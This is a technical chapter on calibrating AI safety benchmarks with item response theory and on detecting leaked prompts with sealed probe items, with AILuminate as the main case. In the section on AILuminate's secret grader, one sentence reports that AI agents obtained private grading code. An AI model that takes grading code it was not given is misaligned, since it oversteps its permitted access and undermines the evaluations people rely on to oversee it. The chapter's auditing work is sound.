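The same audit, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, recalibrated MMLU on 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and on 606 later ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.832, whereas noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to 0.967. The difficulties had a standard deviation of 2.24. If the spread was similar in both groups, a typical item's new difficulty was about 1.1 units from the value its old difficulty predicted. A leak that raised an item's pass rate from 50% to 80% would shift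 its difficulty by 1.39 units if its discrimination (a) were 1, so ordinary change between generations could hide the leak. This comparison should be discounted somewhat, because an item with low discrimination can move far on the difficulty scale while its pass rate hardly changes, and because MMLU is public, so leaks may have caused some of the movement.

Whole-test results are more reliable than results for individual items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calibrated the science benchmark ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and used the results to choose short tests for 322 later models. The average error in predicting a later model's full ARC score was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for models from the same period as the calibration. The error was also 4.4 points when all 321 Mixtral models were withheld from calibration instead.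 Shifts in individual items partly cancel in a total, so a gap averaged over many old and new items is more reliable evidence than a list of items that seem to have drifted.

### Related items

Local independence means that, for models of a given ability, passing one item makes passing another no more or less likely. Near-duplicate items violate this assumption. If five prompts ask for the same dangerous recipe in slightly different words, a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others for the same reason.

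The usual check for local independence is a statistic called Q3. For every answer, the analyst takes the difference between the result and its predicted probability, then correlates these differences across models for each pair of items. A high correlation means that the two items share something beyond the main trait. Q3 is unreliable in small samples. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that Q3 was biased in a sample of 48. The paper simulates data in which local independence holds and sets the cut-off so that 5% of independent pairs exceed it. On a 200-item test, which has 19,900 pairs, the same rule would flag about 1,000 pairs by chance.

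The evidence from large benchmarks is mixed. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found leftover dependence between items under every arrangement of traits they tried. Li and colleagues found that a one-trait model fitted each of five benchmarks acceptably or well, using a test that checks results on pairs of items as well as single items. The fit was worst, though still acceptable, on TruthfulQA, the benchmark closest to safety. Before fitting, Li and colleagues had removed items that barely correlated with the total score, which makes a one-trait model look better. They also fitted each benchmark separately, while Hardy and colleagues combined six.

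Treating related items as independent overstates the evidence for a leak. If items come in groups of m, and the leftover correlation within a group is r, then n items are worth about:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If an evaluator writes 20 probe prompts from four templates, five per template, and the correlation r between results on prompts from the same template is 0.5, the 20 prompts give as much information as about 7 independent ones. The standard error of a 65% pass rate rises from 11 percentage points to 18, so the gap between 90% on the old prompts and 65% on the new ones is about 1.3 standard errors instead of 2.3.

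Treating real test items as independent can greatly overstate the evidence for a difference, as happened with MMLU. Its questions were written in 57 subject blocks, and *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* argues that the effective sample size is closer to 57 than to 14,042. The audit tested whether features of a question's text predict difficulty in the same way for STEM and non-STEM subjects. The p-value for a difference was about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ when items were treated as independent, but 0.06 under the strictest method that accounted for the subject blocks.

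### Related models

Calibration also treats the models as independent test-takers, but many are closely related because developers fine-tune, merge and compress one another's models and train small models on the outputs of large ones. The 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* include only 869 distinct sets of weights and 50 combinations of base family and size.

The safety sample is more varied but also includes many related models. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 88 came from Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI and Google. Some models from other developers were also related, such as a DeepSeek model distilled into Llama and versions of Llama from NVIDIA and Nous Research. Two catalogue entries appeared to serve the same weights, since they agreed with each other slightly more than either agreed with itself on a retest.

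The formula for related items also applies to related models. If 200 models belong to 20 families of ten, and answers to an item within a family have a leftover correlation of 0.3, the 200 models provide about as much information on that item as 54 independent models. The z of 6.1 in the earlier example, where an item's pass rate rose from 50% to 80% with 200 models per calibration, would then fall to about 3.2. The correlation of 0.3 is illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured it on safety prompts.

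Related models still differ on many items, however. In the safety study, a 40-item test of ability failed to separate 41 of the 8,911 pairs of models on any benchmark, and 24 of those 41 pairs came from a single developer. Yet the two models in such a pair typically gave different results on 1,052 items across the full set. Some of that difference is noise, because a hosted model's results on TruthfulQA typically differed from its own earlier results on a quarter of the items.

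Model families can have different response profiles even when their average scores match. On MMLU's high school government and politics questions, Takayama and Shimizu found that models with similar average scores fell into separate bands of estimated ability, one of them made up mostly of Mistral descendants. If one year's calibration contains mostly Llama models and the next contains mostly Qwen models, differences between the families will look like drift over time. Hardy and colleagues found that the contributor recorded for each leaderboard entry explained about 9% of the variation in scores that affects rankings, more than the model's architecture did.

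Randomly splitting the sample cannot reveal this problem, because each half contains models related to those in the other. When the MMLU audit calibrated two random halves of 500 models, the difficulties correlated at 0.992. Splitting the models by generation gave the correlation of 0.832 mentioned above. To test how well a calibration will carry over to the next model family, an evaluator should hold out whole families.

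### Too few models

Even if the models were independent, there would be few of them. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four methods of fitting IRT models under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six popular benchmarks. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The methods that did scale could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few language models or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues warned that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well.

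In the split-half check from the opening section, the top 25 items kept 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With prior assumptions, they kept 68% and 76%. The loss occurs because some items, by chance, divide a small set of models perfectly into those that pass and those that fail. A steeper curve always fits such an item better, so its estimated discrimination keeps growing, and picking the top 25 favours these items.

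Overestimating an item's discrimination can make its difficulty appear to drift when ability changes. For example, if an item with b = 0 has a true discrimination of 1, and that is only 28% of the estimate, the estimate is about 3.6. The IRT model then predicts that a language model at θ = 1 will pass 97% of the time. It will actually pass 73% of the time, so the item will seem to have become much harder. If the true discrimination is 68% of the estimate, the predicted pass rate is 81%, which is still too high but much closer.

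*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) is more optimistic about small samples. It estimates item difficulties from 12 models, repeats the calculation 12 times, leaving out a different model each time, and finds the results stable. But any two of those calculations share at least ten models, so they would agree fairly well even if all of them were inaccurate. A split-half check is harder to pass because it compares estimates from two groups with no models in common.

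In simulations with 100 to 1,000 models, Takayama and Shimizu found that errors in item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Repeated runs of the same model do not count as additional models.

Recording the probability a model assigns to the correct option can help a little, because it carries more information than a pass or a fail. In the same simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 with pass-or-fail results improved item calibration slightly more than adding another 100 with pass-or-fail results. This result depended on the assumption that probabilities are less noisy than pass-or-fail results and measure the same thing. On real MMLU data, however, the two kinds of result gave systematically different ability estimates, and many commercial models do not reveal probabilities. A refusal is also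 a whole response, so an evaluator would usually have to estimate its probability by sampling many times.

### Remedies and their costs

If a test measures several traits, the most direct solution is to keep a separate scale for each. *Messier* (2026) fits separate one-parameter models to five groups of agent benchmarks, including programming and office workflows, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a separate 25-item test for each of their three safety factors. Splitting a fixed set of items makes each estimate less precise. If an evaluator divides 20 probe items among three scales, each gets about seven, and the standard error of a 65% pass rate rises from 11 to 18 percentage points.

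A multidimensional model keeps all the items together and gives each model several abilities. With two traits it becomes:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Here a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on the two traits, and d is how easy the item is. Because the formula adds the traits together, a high value on one can make up for a low value on the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls such abilities compensatory and gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. The abilities needed to refuse a disguised harmful request may not be compensatory. A model has to both detect the harm and tend to refuse, so a strong tendency to refuse can't make up for failing to detect the harm.

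Estimating extra traits requires a lot of data. The largest multidimensional fit by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had about 25,000 parameters for 134 models, so they used it only as a check. Li and colleagues report severe misfit in an earlier method that estimated up to 15 traits from 395 models. Hardy and colleagues found that a general trait plus an independent trait for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general trait alone (an AUC of 0.95 against 0.90). When they also allowed the benchmark traits to correlate, the AUC fell to 0.77, probably because of overfitting.

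Flexible statistical models can also hide the leak that an evaluator is looking for. The latent-space model in *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* places language models and items on a map, and the distance between a language model and an item affects the chance of a pass. If one developer's models had trained on 20 items, the fit could place those models and items closer together and show no misfit. An evaluator using this method to check for drift would have to examine the distances, or estimate the map from language models that could not have seen the test.

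Hierarchical models can account for similarities between language models from the same family. They give each item an overall difficulty plus a deviation for each family. The fit estimates how large these deviations usually are and pulls poorly supported ones towards zero. The evaluator can then flag only items whose shifts are unusual compared with ordinary differences between families. This requires several language models from each of several families, and the fit may not converge. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* describes an attempt to fit a related statistical model with an effect for each subject. Running the fit for longer reversed the sign of two of the nine effects under study, and the audit does not rely on the result.

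Calibrating each family separately is simpler because it compares a new Llama model only with earlier Llama models, but the safety sample contained just 11 models from Meta. Even if all 11 are treated as independent, the difficulty of an item that half of them pass would have a standard error of about 0.6 logits when a = 1. If the earlier Llama models had trained on the test, the baseline would also be contaminated.

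Simulation can show how often any IRT model gives false alarms. *Model or Scaffold?* follows a recommendation by Jiang and colleagues to generate artificial answers from the fitted model, fit the model again to those answers and check whether it recovers the original parameters. A drift check should also include a harder case, in which a simulated new generation of language models improves on only one trait and no item leaks, so that any flagged item is a false alarm.

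### When one trait is good enough

A one-trait model doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. What matters is whether the differences it ignores are small compared with the drift an evaluator wants to detect. If two traits each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r, the difference between a model's two abilities has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). The correlations above give:

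| Pair of traits | Correlation | Typical difference between a model's two abilities |
|---|---|---|
| STEM and non-STEM questions in MMLU | 0.965 | 0.26 |
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Refusal strictness and contextual harm | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Refusal strictness and truthfulness | 0.01 | 1.41 |

If one standard deviation of ability is about one logit, these are also the gaps an uncontaminated model would typically show between items measuring one trait and those measuring the other. A leak that raised a pass rate from 50% to 80%, or by 1.39 logits, would be distinguishable from the gaps in the first two rows but not the last. The HarmBench figure is probably a little too high, because errors in the ability estimates weaken the correlation.

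This supports using a single trait for a narrow test, such as one with only plainly harmful requests and one grader. The support is indirect because the safety study compared whole benchmarks and did not report whether each one measures a single trait. HarmBench also covers several categories of harm, so heavy training on one category could still cause false drift unless the old and new prompts have the same mix of categories.

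## How safety benchmarks replace and protect their items

Developers of safety benchmarks differ in how much of their test material they keep private. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with one that the company developed. Gray Swan keeps the items in the 17 benchmarks of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops industry benchmarks, has described in some detail how it protects the prompts in AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests.

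### AILuminate's official, practice and reserve prompts

The first full version of AILuminate has 24,000 English prompts, spread evenly over 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. According to Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool. The official set produces the published grades and stays secret. The practice set is for developers who want to find problems before an official test. A tenth of it is public, and the rest is available on request. (MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes the public prompts as a sample of the official test, but the technical paper and the MLCommons announcement of the dataset both place them in the practice set.)

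Because MLCommons split the prompts at random between the practice and official sets, a gap between a model's scores on the two would be easy to interpret. If the model passed about 95% of each set, the standard error of the difference would be 0.3 percentage points, and the comparison would detect a true gap of 0.8 points about 80% of the time. The real standard error is somewhat larger, because suppliers could write some prompts as variants of one original. MLCommons could make this comparison for any model that takes both tests, since its online practice test uses the same private grader as the official one. It does not appear to have published such a comparison, and developers are not allowed to publish practice results under its name.

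That comparison would reveal tuning on the practice prompts, but not a leak of the official ones. To detect a leak, MLCommons has reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set and monitor for overfitting. These are the closest thing to probe items in any operating safety benchmark described here. MLCommons does not seem to have said how many there are, or whether they count towards the grade when it first uses them.

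AILuminate also keeps its grader secret. The grader is a group of language models that jointly mark each response as acceptable or not. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a developer who had the grader could use it to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the model fully safe. OpenAI says some of its own agents obtained private grading code in July 2026, so evaluators may have to protect a grader from models as well as developers.

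MLCommons also bars developers from tuning a system to refuse selectively on the topics in the hazard categories, and requires that the system they advertise be the one that was tested. A breach, even an accidental one, can lead to a permanent ban. The tuning rule covers a form of gaming that probe items would miss, since a model tuned to refuse anything in the 12 categories would do better on official, practice and reserve prompts alike.

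### The plan to rotate prompts

In April 2026 MLCommons announced a Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, which is to replace prompts when their results suggest they have become less useful. For example, a prompt might no longer separate safer models from less safe ones, nearly every model might pass it, or its results might start to correlate with those of another prompt. The measurements will draw on item response theory (IRT). Whenever prompts are added or removed, the system will recalculate the balance of hazard categories, difficulty and language, and contributors will write new prompts to fill any gaps.

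MLCommons also plans to recruit more authors, including volunteers from its member organisations and members of the public who pass a qualification process. Human reviewers will take over prompts when the automatic grader is unsure. MLCommons justifies this by citing Messing (2026), who found that disagreement between graders over particular items accounts for 44% to 61% of the measurement variance in safety evaluations.

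MLCommons already uses the secret official set, the practice tests and the private grader. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 59,624 test prompts and 109 benchmarked models across the AILuminate family, which now includes French, Chinese and jailbreak tests. Rotation based on item statistics is newer. MLCommons said it would build the first parts during 2026 and explain the selection criteria in a technical paper. As of early December 2026, it seemed to have neither published the paper nor reported retiring any prompts under the new system.

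The paper will need to explain how many models must answer a prompt before the system retires it. Even if all 109 models had answered the same prompts, that would be a small sample for calibration. Saturation may be a more common reason for retirement than leaks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that several frontier models received "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate in ordinary use, though every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

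Rotating prompts would keep the benchmark useful but would not necessarily reveal whether earlier grades were inflated. The system can replace a prompt that no longer distinguishes between models, even if no one has determined why. Someone who relied on last year's grades would still want to know whether the prompt had leaked or the models had become safer.

### What the longevity scores measure

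As evidence that AILuminate holds up over time, MLCommons cites its longevity score of 75 out of 100, compared with a median of 5 for 26 benchmarks. The scores come from BenchRisk, a rating scheme in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The rounded scores in the paper give a median of 5.5. ARC-AGI-Private, a puzzle benchmark with a hidden test set, came second with 52, and no other benchmark scored above 28. Anthropic Red Team scored 5 and TruthfulQA scored 0.

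McGregor and colleagues listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 countermeasures. Each problem starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity chosen by expert judgement, and a benchmark earns points for countermeasures that reduce either. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts testing on demand, and the raters judged that this would cut the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8), so AILuminate earns 0.56 points.

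A longevity score therefore measures precautions, not how long a benchmark has remained useful. McGregor and colleagues compared the scores with how fast models improved on seven benchmarks, but concluded that they had too few long-lived benchmarks to validate the scores. They attribute most of the low scores to academic authors publishing their data so others can reproduce the results.

MLCommons calls BenchRisk an independent framework, but the BenchRisk and AILuminate papers share several authors, including Sean McGregor and Heather Frase. BenchRisk also accepts benchmark authors' statements about their own practices without requiring evidence. AILuminate's score of 75 is reasonable evidence that it takes more precautions than most benchmarks, but weak evidence about how long its prompts will last.

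### Testing a model exposes the prompts

When an evaluator tests a hosted model through an API, the interface for sending requests to a provider's servers, the provider receives every prompt in full, whereas an exam candidate remembers only part of a test. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the provider can log each prompt, which could then end up in training data. A contract can forbid this, but an outside evaluator has little means of checking. A probe item may therefore be fresh only the first time it is used with each developer's models.

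Safety prompts are also hard to send unnoticed, because thousands of requests for help with crimes and weapons would trigger a provider's abuse detection. MLCommons therefore arranges approved channels with providers. These channels presumably also let the provider identify the test traffic, which would make it easier to store the prompts or treat them differently.

Evaluators can limit the exposure of their prompts. Truong and colleagues report that SEAL, a set of private leaderboards run by the data company Scale AI, blocks models that may already have seen its prompts through an API. An evaluator can also run open-weight models on its own computers, which reveals nothing to their developers. Using a hosted model to help write the prompts increases exposure, since the provider may see them before the first test. MLCommons describes AILuminate's prompts as human-authored, but McGregor and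 colleagues list AILuminate among the benchmarks that deliberately used language models to produce prompts.

Even a hidden test leaks some information through its scores, because a developer can submit many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, another chapter of the textbook on AI measurement, describes a defence that resembles a probe check. The evaluator scores each model on a public reference set and on a fresh hidden set, and adds random noise to the hidden score. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, η, the evaluator publishes only the public score, and otherwise publishes the noisy hidden score.

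For noise with a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε, a developer who is not gaming the test would trigger the alarm with probability:

P(false alarm) = exp(−εη)

With εη = 3, this is about 5%. The formula leaves out sampling error, which would be 5 percentage points for a hidden set of 100 prompts and a pass rate of 50%, so the actual false-alarm rate could be much higher. The method also limits only what developers learn from scores, so it can't protect prompts that pass through a developer's own servers.

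The chapter shows that even with new prompts, a developer who sees enough batches can learn what kinds the evaluator tends to write and train for them. Scores on fresh probes of the same kinds would then be inflated too. The chapter's remedy is to keep adding prompts in areas the test has neglected, for example after users report a failure. An evaluator who does this has to divide the new prompts at random between scored items and probes, so that both sets cover the same topics.

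### Private prompts and public methods

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. Content includes the prompts, the answer key, the rules for scoring a response and the method of combining scores. Design means the trait the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it measures that trait. The SAT works roughly this way, since College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. MLCommons takes a similar position on AILuminate.

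The case for secrecy draws on economic models in which hiding part of a test reduces the benefit of gaming it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on the models' assumptions, and that openness can be better if people respond to a known test by genuinely improving. For a safety test, the better choice depends on whether training on the public prompts teaches a model to handle harmful requests generally or only those prompts.

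The main objection to private items is that outsiders can't check them and have to trust that the prompts are sensible, the grader is accurate and every company gets the same treatment. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) noted that the wider community could not corroborate the results of private safety tests by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. An evaluator may also have a commercial interest in the results. Truong and colleagues cite Scale AI, which both tests models and sells training data to their developers, so its clients might receive data that resembles the test. Publishing the design does little to settle these doubts.

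*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should release detailed data, including the text of each item, the testing conditions and every model's response. Its repository, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The paper argues that developers can more easily filter published items out of their training data, and that outsiders can use the responses to investigate suspected contamination. Evaluators already have the responses, so releasing them requires formatting and checking but no new model runs.

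The filtering argument holds only if developers want to filter and can recognise paraphrases. The auditing argument is stronger, because a faulty answer key or an unfair grader can go uncorrected for years if outsiders cannot see it. The paper accepts compromises, including held-out items, access for verified researchers and release after an embargo. An evaluator could also immediately publish a table of passes and failures with code numbers in place of the prompts. Outsiders could then recalculate item difficulties and check an alarm, although they would need the prompts and responses to check the grading.

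### A protocol for probe items

The protocol below is for a test with 1,000 scored prompts and four rounds a year. Each step's record so far is in brackets.

1. Random assignment (tried on AI). Write all the prompts to one specification before the first test. Keep prompts from the same template together and divide them at random within each hazard category into 1,000 scored prompts and four sealed batches of 100 probes. MLCommons used a random split for AILuminate's official and practice sets, though it has not reported using it to look for leaks.

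2. Placement (tried only in exams). Mix one batch of probes with the scored prompts in random order. Use a fresh conversation for each prompt, and the same system prompt, settings and grader throughout. If the evaluator sent the probes a week later, the provider might have changed the model in the meantime.

3. First use (untried). Start with open-weight models on the evaluator's own computers. Then send the batch to all the hosted models due for testing within a few days, and record which companies have received it. Open a new batch for the next round. SEAL's policy on previously exposed models is the nearest existing practice, but it concerns scored prompts.

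4. Re-running old models (tried on AI). Keep about 20 open-weight models whose training ended before anyone wrote the prompts, together with the software that runs them. Test them on each new batch, and subtract their average gap between scored and probe prompts from a new model's. Regrade some of their stored answers to check that the grader has not changed. Li's experiments tested regrading, though not on safety prompts.

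5. Alarm threshold (untried). Before each round, decide how large an advantage on the scored prompts, in logits, will trigger a review. GIM's planned rule of two standard errors would have flagged around half of its clean configurations, so it is safer to base the threshold on the old models' gaps. If an uncontaminated new model behaves like the 20 old ones, it has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the largest of their gaps. That would mean about two false alarms in 40 tests. New model families may differ more, which would raise the number.

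6. Human review (tried on AI). After an alarm, ask reviewers who don't know which prompts are probes to check the grading and look for differences in topic or wording. Search for the scored prompts online, and see whether the model can complete them from their opening words. People already check a small share of AILuminate's automatic grades, but to measure the grader's accuracy and not to investigate leaks.

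7. Retirement (tried only in exams). If review finds no other explanation for the gap, replace the whole scored set, because the evidence concerns the average and can't identify which prompts leaked. The evaluator can retire saturated prompts one at a time, but must apply the same rule to the probes. Removing only the easiest scored prompts would make that set harder and could hide a leak. Used probes can replace retired prompts, as they do in exams. Some AI benchmarks, such as LiveBench, already refresh their questions, but retiring individual items because of their calibrated statistics is still only a plan at MLCommons.

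8. Disclosure (tried on AI). Publish the design and the alarm rule before testing. Afterwards, publish both pass rates and their standard errors for every model, including those that raised no alarm, and the record of which companies received which batches. Release the text of retired prompts after an embargo. Stanford's HELM already publishes nearly all its prompts and model outputs, but no safety benchmark appears to report results on unscored probes.

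### The cost in prompts and model runs

The evaluator has to write 1,400 prompts for the first year. If the prompts are independent, comparing a batch of 100 probes with 1,000 scored prompts has about an 80% chance of revealing a true gap between pass rates of 65% and 50%. If a leak were confirmed, the evaluator would have to write another 1,000 scored prompts, minus any that used probes could replace.

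If ten new hosted models take the test in each round, the first year requires this many responses:

| Task | Responses |
|---|---|
| 40 hosted models on 1,000 scored prompts | 40,000 |
| 40 hosted models on 100 probes each | 4,000 |
| 20 old models on the scored prompts, once | 20,000 |
| 20 old models on four batches of probes | 8,000 |
| Total | 72,000 |

That is as many responses as six official AILuminate tests. Without the probes and the old models, the evaluator would need 40,000 responses. The total falls to 52,000 in later years if the scored set stays the same.

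Shorter tests could save far more than the probes cost. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items are enough to estimate a model's score on several safety benchmarks, cutting evaluation costs by 97% to 99%. Shorter tests also expose fewer prompts. But an adaptive test tends to reuse the most informative items, and ten items are far too few for a comparison with probes.

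Writing the prompts is probably the harder part to pay for. There seems to be no published price for a safety prompt. Three suppliers each wrote about 8,000 of AILuminate's 24,000 prompts, and MLCommons considered cost when choosing the suppliers. In a separate project that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 2,000 Hindi prompts on hate and sex-related crimes. The protocol's 1,400 prompts would be a smaller commission than Tattle's.

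The evaluator needs many more probes if models pass nearly everything. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap between pass rates of 99% and 97% would require about 700 probes per round instead of 100, or 2,800 a year. Writing harder prompts for both sets would take less work, if the evaluator can find requests that current models still handle badly.
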